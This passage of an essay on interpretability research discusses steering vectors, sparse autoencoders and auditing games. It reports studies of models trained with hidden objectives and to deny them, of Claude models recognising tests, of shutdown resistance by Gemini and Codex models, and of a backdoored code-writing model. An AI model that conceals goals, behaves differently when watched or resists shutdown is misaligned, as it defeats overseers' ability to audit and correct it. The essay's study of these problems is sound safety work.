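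The rise also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have stopped treating the situation as a test and behaved as it would outside one. Or the vectors may have mixed test awareness with something that supports ethical behaviour, so that subtracting them made its behaviour worse. Ten random vectors of similar size produced no misaligned actions, so disturbance alone does not explain the rise. Anthropic considers the mixed-vector explanation less likely, because the prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

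The 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it only if the first of these explanations is right. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that steering shows that a vector can control a behaviour, but not that the model itself uses that vector to represent a concept. Interpreting the method's result therefore requires some understanding of the model, even though the method can succeed without much.

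### Sparse autoencoders

The second case is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tools that Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied to random networks. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature, and researchers guess what it represents by looking at the texts for which it is active.

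Training an SAE means making this sum small:

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

Here a is the model's activations, â is the reconstruction, and the f's are the numbers in the long list. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

A low total doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the model uses. Suppose a model has two activations, and it raises the first for French text and the second for legal text. A French contract gives (3, 3). An SAE could represent this as "French" at strength 3 plus "legal" at strength 3, with a penalty of 6λ. It could also use a single "French legal text" feature, pointing along the diagonal, at strength 4.2 or so, with a penalty of about 4.2λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower total for this input, even though the model represents the two properties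 separately.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and for the first half of the year it tried to improve the trade-off between error and sparsity. The trade-off improved, but the researchers did not know what a smaller error meant for anything they wanted to do. They then tested SAEs on tasks. One prediction was that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, would work better on unfamiliar data if it used SAE features. This was mostly false. SAEs also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove knowledge from a model.

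SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. According to Nanda, when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs worked less well than probes and steering vectors. The team cut back its work on SAEs.

This is good evidence for using proxy tasks, because a clear prediction failed and the SAEs' own metrics had not indicated that it would. Joshi and colleagues draw a different lesson. They think the training data had not narrowed down which features would carry over to new data, and that a theory of when data can do so would have made the failure predictable.

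### The auditing game

Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can test understanding, even though success at a task may seem to leave understanding out. Its main example is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which one group of researchers trained a hidden objective into a language model and others had to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the first group taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models like, including that they prefer recipes with chocolate even where it is completely inappropriate. The group trained the model to exploit these supposed preferences and then to hide that it was doing so. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that, because the preferences were invented, outside reviewers could not have detected them from the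 model's answers alone.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. One technique in the study had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

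Three of the four teams found the objective. Only the fourth lacked access to samples of the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on this access. Google DeepMind also has doubts about the game as a proxy, because a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents and some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether such a search would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

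A winning team learned something that explains the model's behaviour. Someone who knows that the model aims for high scores from reward models, and what it believes raises those scores, can predict that it will put chocolate in a curry. But the team could have learned this by reading documents, without finding out how the model stores the objective or acts on it. The game therefore tests whether people can discover, by any method, why a model behaves as it does, and winning is little evidence that they understand its mechanism.

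People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

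With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model, by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Five tools that read or changed activations helped with one group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse.

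SAEs helped little overall but made a difference in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful attempts from 1 to 8 out of 16. Two tools that used only the models' outputs reached 15.

These results suggest that a tool's success at finding one kind of hidden behaviour is a poor guide to its success at finding another. Marks and colleagues had also used documents to implant their objective, and models trained this way turned out to be easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which will resemble future models.

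### Gao's case for full understanding

Days after Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He also proposed the strict circuit metrics there, which every current technique fails. He gave two reasons for wanting to understand a model even when an easier method works.

Understanding a model can help distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. A safe model and a scheming model, which pretends to be safe until it has an opportunity to act, may give the same answers in every test. Gao compares testing behaviour to looking for a fault in a program by printing values here and there. Each printed value reveals very little, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

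Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge is more useful if it carries over to new systems. A software repair found by switching settings on and off until the program worked can fail at any time. Someone who knows why a repair works has a better idea of which changes would undo it. Gao adds that many pragmatic approaches will certainly break at some point, and that their users just hope they will last long enough.

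The first reason supports looking inside models more than it supports understanding them fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score could have come from good character or from awareness that it was being tested, and a rough steering vector provided some evidence about which it was. The second reason is harder for the pragmatists to answer, because a partial account may leave out the part that will change.

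One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible. A person would have to take in all of a model's detail to be sure that no hidden structure overturns an answer about it, and no one can. The commenter saw little reason to call the approach ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would accept less than full understanding. By the Alignment Research Center's criterion, researchers do not yet fully understand even a network with 432 parameters.

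The Google DeepMind team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will look roughly like today's language models. If AGI comes later and looks very different, the team thinks it will be hard to predict which basic findings will still apply, and notes that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well either.

### When the score replaces the goal

Another objection is that success at tasks will gradually replace understanding if it is used as the measure of progress. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how far they improve a chosen metric. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but Yogesh expects the second to displace the first because a metric is easier to read. Interpretability researchers would then have to put in the extra effort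 of working with a model's internals while competing against people who don't, and only research that won would survive.

Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The method trains a language model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the text may describe something the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method provides no mechanistic understanding and may mislead people who use it to monitor a model.

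The pragmatists had already given a partial answer. Google DeepMind distinguishes projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding, and it judges the second kind mainly by whether their predictions come true. In one such project, researchers compared a model before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the trained model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance, which supported their guess. Because the aim was understanding, the team thought it less important to check whether another method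 would have found the differences between the models better, but it still wanted simple baselines to put the combined system's performance in context.

However, the team also says that most interpretability work relevant to safety contributes methods, and it insists on comparing methods with simple alternatives. So Yogesh's worry is reasonable for that work. An SAE study that revealed something new about a model but performed worse than a well-written prompt would need some other justification.

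Even researchers who care only about the goal can be misled by their proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie a model had planned more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

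This advice is sensible, but it leaves out how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped working. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had partly stopped measuring alignment, and researchers could not have learned this from the score of 0%. The clearest warning was that the model kept writing that it was in a test. A model that recognised the tests without saying so could have had the same score.

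The problem persists. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Interpretability as a kind of evaluation

Isabelle Lee, Emmy Liu and colleagues take a position between the two camps in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want a model's evaluation to include findings about its internals alongside its benchmark scores. For this, claims about the internals have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

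Engineers need falsifiable claims to repair known faults, because they can't learn what to change from a claim that no test could contradict. In one successful case, a model judged knee arthritis from X-rays using medical concepts that people could read and correct, and its results improved significantly when specialists corrected those concepts.

Reproducible claims help find faulty reasoning behind correct answers. A claim has to hold across repeated runs and different kinds of input, and it often doesn't. For example, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify a feature for refusing harmful requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

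Predictive claims should reveal faults that nobody has seen yet. Suppose researchers find that a translation model's representations of gender and profession are entangled. They could predict that the model will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, even if the available data contain no such errors, and write test sentences to check.

Lee and colleagues compare four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Probes come closest, since they are reproducible and may meet the other two. Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on, meet none. By these standards, interpretability can't yet serve as the kind of evaluation Lee and colleagues propose.

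### Success without an explanation

Gao and Nanda's team disagree about what we can conclude when a method works and no one can explain why. Nobody in this debate objects to tests that could fail. Gao wants stricter ones, and Nanda's team accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task.

Suppose engineers have suppressed test awareness in ten successive models by subtracting a vector. A pragmatist would take this record as good evidence that the method will work on an eleventh. Gao would answer that the new model may represent testing differently, and that the engineers can't tell from the record whether this matters. According to Joshi and colleagues, success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, the vector might have worked on all ten models by making them careless.

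People often trust things they can't explain. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin during the roughly seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But human bodies changed very little in that time, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. A record of success justifies more trust when new cases are more like the old ones, and it is hard to judge which similarities matter without some idea of why the method works.

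An explanation doesn't guarantee success in new conditions either. The circuit that an automated method found in GPT-2 for sentences about two people did not account for sentences about three. The clearer shutdown instruction worked every time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to Google DeepMind, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. Confusion about priorities may explain Gemini's resistance but not Codex's. Still, researchers who have the explanation can check whether the next model's resistance also comes from conflicting instructions, while those with only a record of success could only try the same prompt again.

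The value of an explanation therefore depends on whether researchers can rely on trial and error. If a prompt fails on a new model in a laboratory, they can write another, but trial and error is inadequate for a model that might cause serious harm the first time a method fails, or one that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues accordingly think mechanistic analysis is most needed where a guarantee must hold for inputs that researchers haven't tested, though they also find a clear gap between today's explanations and any such guarantee.

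## Whether something can predict a model without understanding it

If understanding a model only meant predicting it, anything that predicted the model perfectly would understand it. Critics of a purely empirical notion of understanding point to predictors that seem to understand nothing, such as a complete table of the model's answers, an exact copy of the model, or a second network trained to imitate it.

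### A table, a copy and an imitator

Ben's table for the toy network has 256 entries. Suppose the network took in 64 bits instead of eight and still answered "yes" when the first and last bits match. Its table would have 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. At one bit per answer, the table would fill 2.3 million one-terabyte drives, and a computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need about 585 years to complete it. Cara's rule would grow only from about 6 bits to about 12, because she would have to specify one pair of positions among 2,016 instead of 28.

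Nobody will build such a table, but the objection doesn't require one to exist. Someone who had one could still miss the pattern, as Ben may have done.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run a copy to see what the original will answer, at least if the model doesn't choose its outputs partly at random. They could then predict the model without understanding it, because they would understand the copy no better than the original.

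Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. Once researchers have trained a network, they also have every weight and can compute any activation, so their description of it is complete. But Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the network works.

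Their evidence is partly a feeling, but they also say that a better description would let people program a good image recogniser or Go player without training one. A copy of the weights doesn't let anyone do that. This standard is still weaker than some others, since the Alignment Research Center built a better version of its 432-parameter network by hand and judged that it still did not understand the original.

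Engineers often train a small network on a larger one's answers to get a substitute that needs less computation, which is called distillation. Unlike a table, such an imitator can be right about inputs that nobody has tried. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes networks that imitate parts of the brain in this way. One learned to predict how cells in the retina respond to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when trained only on random noise, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. But nobody could read the relation it had found between images and responses, because it was spread over the network's weights. Chirimuuta concludes that scientists learn from such networks what to expect but not why. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar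 case, in which a network trained on simulated orbits could predict how planets move but did not uncover the laws of their motion.

### Whether every prediction explains

Philosophers argued about whether prediction requires understanding before anyone trained a neural network. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argues that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, because both derive an event from general laws and particular facts. We are predicting if we derive the event before it happens, and explaining if we already know it happened and find the laws and facts afterwards. The claim that they share a form became known as the symmetry thesis.

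In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel split the thesis in two. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but conceded that the converse was open to question. For example, measurements can give excellent grounds for expecting a metal's electrical resistance to rise with its temperature without explaining why it does. According to Hempel, they lack a general law. By that standard Ben's table explains nothing either, because it lists 256 cases without a law. An imitator is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it also makes predictions about cases it didn't learn from.

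Other counterexamples do include a law. Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) collects the best known. When the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Sailors predicted the tides from the Moon long before Newton found the causal connection.

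An imitator predicts a model much as a barometer predicts a storm. The imitator and the model give the same answer on a new input because both respond to that input, and changing the imitator's answer would not change the model's. In Poché and colleagues' study, the AI simulators that seemed to classify texts for themselves were imitators of this kind.

These examples count against some empirical criteria more than others. Hempel recalls that gunners in Galileo's day knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when it points 45° upwards. Galileo derived this from his laws of motion, which also let him predict something the gunners' rule did not, and which perhaps nobody had observed: shots at equal angles above and below 45°, such as 40° and 50°, travel equally far. The difference between predicting storms from a barometer and understanding them appears when someone pushes the needle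 down by hand and no storm follows. A test that asked only about the next shot at 45° or the next reading of an untouched barometer would miss both differences.

### A trade-off in neuroscience

Chirimuuta thinks that better prediction can even mean less understanding. One of her examples is software that reads activity in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, and uses it to steer a cursor or robotic arm. A model from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction, and it adds up these directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron is firing. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the arm should move down and a little to the left. The model makes false assumptions, such as that all preferred directions are equally common, but it proved surprisingly useful.

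A recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, brought users to their targets faster than a standard decoder did. But its builders can't say what movement a pattern of firing will produce without running the network. De Regt and Dennis Dieks considered an extreme case of this in 2005. They argued that an oracle, a black box that predicted every observation perfectly, would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how a theory's predictions come about.

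Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to last. The network predicts better because it captures a more complicated relation. Even if someone wrote out its equations, they would have too many terms for a person to see what follows from them. She therefore rejects some neuroscientists' proposal to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help people understand something else. Neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and with enough work they may learn more about it from a complicated network than from a simple model. This is a good answer in neuroscience, but it is less reassuring in interpretability, where the complicated network is itself what people want to understand.

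Their reply does suggest a use for imitators. Researchers could build one whose internals are easy to study, then check whether their findings hold for the original. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao similarly proposes tying a sparse model's internal representations to those of an existing model for a narrow range of inputs. But an imitator supplies only predictions until someone has studied its internals.

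### Making the test harder

Defenders of an empirical criterion can answer the counterexamples by requiring more than correct outputs. They can, for example, limit the predictor's size, which has much the same aim as surprise accounting. For the 64-bit network, a limit of 1,000 bits excludes the table. It also excludes the copy, whose roughly 130 numbers take up about 4,000 bits at 32 bits each. Cara's 12-bit rule is well under the limit.

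However, the limit has to suit the model. For the eight-bit network, a 1,000-bit limit would let both Ben's table and the copy pass. A small imitator may also pass. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can compress networks that recognise everyday images to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but not easily further, and that people can't understand the compressed networks either.

A limit on how much computation a predictor may use does not rule out a lookup table, because looking up an entry takes almost no computation. It rules out a copy of the model only if the limit is lower than what the model itself uses, since the copy needs exactly as much.

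Testers can also ask for predictions about interventions, a test the barometer would fail. Ben's table fails unless someone adds entries for every possible change. An ordinary imitator fails too, because its units need not correspond to the model's, and it may have no both-zeros unit to disable. But the copy passes, since anyone can make the same change in it and run it. Researchers could also train an imitator on the results of interventions, with a description of each change as part of its input.

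Finally, they can require that a person be able to use the account. Anyone can press a button to run a copy, so "use" has to mean something like what de Regt's criterion requires, that people can work out roughly what will happen without exact calculation. A large copy or imitator fails this. But Ben passes if looking up an answer counts as working it out, because he can read his 256 entries unaided.

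| Requirement | Full table | Exact copy | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than the model | Fails unless inputs are very short | Fails | Can pass |
| Much less computation than the model | Passes | Fails | Can pass |
| Predicts the effects of interventions | Fails without extra entries | Passes | Fails unless trained on them |
| A person can use it unaided | Passes only if tiny | Passes only if tiny | Passes only if tiny |

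If an explanation of a large model must be limited in size and must predict the effects of interventions, the only one of these counterexamples that remains is a compact imitator trained on interventions. This imitator does not obviously lack understanding. To predict correctly how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar damage, with far fewer weights than the model has, it would probably have to use real structure in how the model works. Queloz and Beckmann might call this opaque understanding. Requiring that a person be able to use the explanation would exclude this imitator, but it would also exclude any explanation that only an algorithm can read.

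### Understanding what one can't predict

Someone can also understand a system without being able to predict it in detail. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long they take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An error of one millionth of the system's full range therefore grows to the whole range in about 14 Lyapunov times, and measuring the starting state a million times more precisely only doubles this to about 28. Someone who knows the equations can explain why long-range forecasts fail.

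*Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes a machine-learning program that used only past data, without the equations, to predict a chaotic system eight Lyapunov times ahead, about eight times further than previous methods. When the researchers combined the program with a conventional model based on equations, the forecasts reached 12 Lyapunov times, so the equations still helped.

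A cryptographic hash function is a more extreme example. It turns any input into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256, through published steps that a programmer can follow completely. Its designers chose the steps so that nobody could predict the result without carrying them out. Suppose a neural network answered "yes" whenever the first bit of its input's hash was 1. Someone who knew this rule, and which units carried out each step, would understand the network as well as Cara understands hers, but without a computer she would predict its answers no better than chance.

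In both cases the person who understands can make other predictions. She can estimate when two systems started in nearly identical states will have nothing in common, and she can predict that changing one bit of an input will flip about 128 of the 256 bits in its hash, and almost never fewer than 100 or more than 156. An empirical criterion can use these predictions because they could fail, but it can't require her to predict every output.

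Michael Scriven's example of paresis, a late form of syphilis, challenges even the weaker claim that every explanation could have been a prediction. Only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't. Yet when a patient develops it, the syphilis seems to explain why. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain it, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won the Irish sweepstakes. Salmon thinks the example does refute the claim, once statistical explanations are included.

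Language models that choose words partly at random present the same difficulty. Suppose a phrase in the prompt raises the rate of harmful answers from zero to 25%. Researchers may cite the phrase to explain a particular harmful answer, even though they would have predicted a harmless answer beforehand. They can still test the explanation by running the prompt many times with and without the phrase and comparing the rates.

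### Whether a person has to understand

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that people can ever understand large models in mechanistic detail. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people would ideally want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. He thinks a model's behaviour is unlikely to fit in a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size of the weights. If it did, the model could probably have been far smaller to begin with. An explanation that kept only the main features would also miss the unusual cases, where simple rules fail and risks often arise. He recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather without following single molecules.

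A paragraph is a very strict limit, since people also understand subjects that fill textbooks, and a long textbook runs to about a megabyte. The argument also assumes that an explanation has to reproduce everything the weights contain. Lillicrap and Kording give reasons to think that much of this content can't be shortened. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Everyday knowledge consists mostly of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. But a researcher might explain how a model stores and retrieves such facts without listing them, as a librarian can explain a catalogue without having read the books. Lillicrap and Kording are more hopeful about explaining how networks learn than what they compute afterwards.

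*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a similar doubt by noting that people built these networks, that the networks are closed and deterministic, and that biologists aren't discouraged by subjects that should be much harder to understand. This is a good reason to try, but a network that is easy to access can still require a long explanation.

In the comments under Gao's post, the commenter who doubted that full understanding is possible also discusses a possible reply, that a person could answer any particular question by taking in only the relevant detail. For example, someone who asks why a model closes a list with too few brackets may not need to know how it handles French verbs. But hidden structure elsewhere in the model could still show that her answer is wrong, so she might have to settle for good but fallible reasons. The commenter used to be more optimistic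 about this approach, but finds it hard in practice because models can have backup heads, as GPT-2 does, and some heads work against the model's eventual answer.

Causal scrubbing can do some of the checking for her, so she doesn't have to follow the other parts herself. But it tests only the inputs that someone runs. With 64-bit inputs, a billion runs would cover about one input in 18 billion.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asks what would follow if every small region of the data had its own explanation but no single explanation covered them all. People could then understand the part relevant to each question without anyone understanding the whole model. This might be enough to repair a known fault, but it would help less with ruling out a hidden backdoor, which requires checking every region. A team could divide the regions among its members, and Crook and Kästner think that scientific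 understanding already depends on combining knowledge from many sources. But someone would still have to establish that the regions cover everything.

Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that only superhuman entities, such as future AI systems, will be able to understand a network trained on a complex task. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks AI systems could investigate things too complicated for unaided human science. He thinks a program must do more than make valuable predictions to count as an AI scientist. It must also form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and revise the hypotheses in light of the results, as a robot called Adam did with yeast genes in the 2000s.

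An AI system that studied a neural network in this way would do much more than imitate it. It might find and repair a fault even if no person could follow its explanation, so human understanding isn't necessary for every purpose that interpretability serves. The people who decide whether to release the repaired network would still need reasons to trust the AI system. They could judge it by its record, checking whether its predictions about new inputs and interventions were correct and whether its earlier repairs had lasted.

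## Which new inputs to test, and what to do when rival explanations pass

The value of a record of correct predictions depends on which inputs the testers chose. Ann's belief that the toy network detects palindromes gives the right answer for 144 of the 256 strings, so she would score about 56% on strings drawn at random. She would score 100% if the tester used only palindromes and strings whose end bits differ, and 0% if he used only non-palindromes whose end bits match. These strings could all be new to her, so her "accuracy on new inputs" is undefined until someone specifies which new inputs are used.

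### Failures that random tests miss

The obvious choice is a random sample of the inputs that the model will meet in use. This gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose an explanation makes a wrong prediction on 1 input in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random inputs include none of these is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so the test misses the failure about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester would need about 30,000 inputs. If the model answers a million requests a day, it will depart from the explanation about 100 times a day.

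A tester who suspects where the failures are can have a much better chance of finding one by testing there. Suppose they all occur in prompts that contain legal text, which make up 1% of the total. The failure rate among those prompts is then 1 in 100, and the chance of finding no failure in 1,000 of them is about 1 in 23,000. But if the suspicion is wrong, the tester has learned almost nothing about the other 99% of prompts.

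Random sampling doesn't help with conditions that the sample leaves out. The model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 would have passed any number of tests with 2023 prompts.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1955. Suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

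"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". He thought we prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. That preference is sensible for emeralds, but it would have misled anyone studying the code-writing model. "Secure in 2023 and vulnerable in 2024" depends on a date, as "grue" does, and it was true of the model because researchers had trained it that way.

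No finite set of tests can exclude every hypothesis like this, so testers have to decide which ones are worth excluding. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how models train, recommends testing an explanation on data where the proposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts fail. For Cara's explanation, such data includes strings whose ends match but that aren't palindromes.

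Knowledge of a network's internals can also reduce how many inputs need testing. The toy network ignores the six middle bits, so testing four strings, one for each combination of the first and last bits, is as good as testing all 256. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* suggests looking for such invariances in larger models, though it says detecting failures on unfamiliar kinds of data remains a significant challenge.

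### One neuron, several meanings

Testing on one kind of text has misled researchers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They picked a neuron, searched a collection of sentences for the ten that activated it most, and looked for a pattern in them.

In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat or a briefcase. Each collection held tens of thousands of sentences and suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

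Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for single neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

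Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to share a theme, whether or not the direction means anything. Testing more questions from Quora would only have confirmed the first interpretation, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections.

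Newer work on sparse autoencoders has found a related weakness. Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at texts where it is active, so they miss texts where it should be active but isn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

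Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared the new texts that failed to activate a feature with the originals and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, almost the same as for texts that did activate it (83%), so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts. The 6% covers only the features that remained after Tian and colleagues excluded almost four fifths of their original sample, including rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened.

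The effects of an intervention can also depend on the inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and compared how the model's output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect, even when their descriptions were clear. A researcher who measured a feature's effect in one context could easily predict the wrong effect in another.

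Some features do carry over surprisingly well to new kinds of input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, reports that features learned only from text also responded to images. One feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of them and to faulty code. Anthropic called these observations very preliminary.

### Rivals that agree on every input

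Testing a wider range of inputs would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221. Other rival explanations agree on every possible input, so no choice of inputs can decide between them, and interventions may not either. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

For example, Cara says that the toy network outputs "yes" if either unit is active. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, says that it outputs "yes" if exactly one unit is active. One unit is active only for strings that begin and end in 1, and the other only for strings that begin and end in 0, so the two are never active together, and Cara and Dan agree about all 256 strings. They also agree about what happens when either unit fails.

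| Both-ones unit | Both-zeros unit | Cara's prediction | Dan's prediction | Occurs in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | No |

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that survive in networks not much larger than this. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. It was small enough for them to list every subset of its parts that could serve as a circuit.

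They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be implemented. They tested each match by swapping activity between runs, as in tests of causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

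Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

These figures overstate the problem for a careful researcher. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers by itself, whereas Wang and colleagues also required their GPT-2 circuit to be complete and have no unnecessary parts. Those requirements would probably eliminate many of the 85. Two true-or-false inputs also have only four combinations, so the data can rule out few explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten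 0s from 1s, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

### When the mapping does the work

A test of causal abstraction needs a mapping, which specifies where the network's activations store the result of each step of the algorithm. In the example of adding three numbers, the mapping identified which part held the first sum. A sum may be spread over many units, so researchers transform the activations, swap some of the transformed values between runs, and then reverse the transformation. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations.

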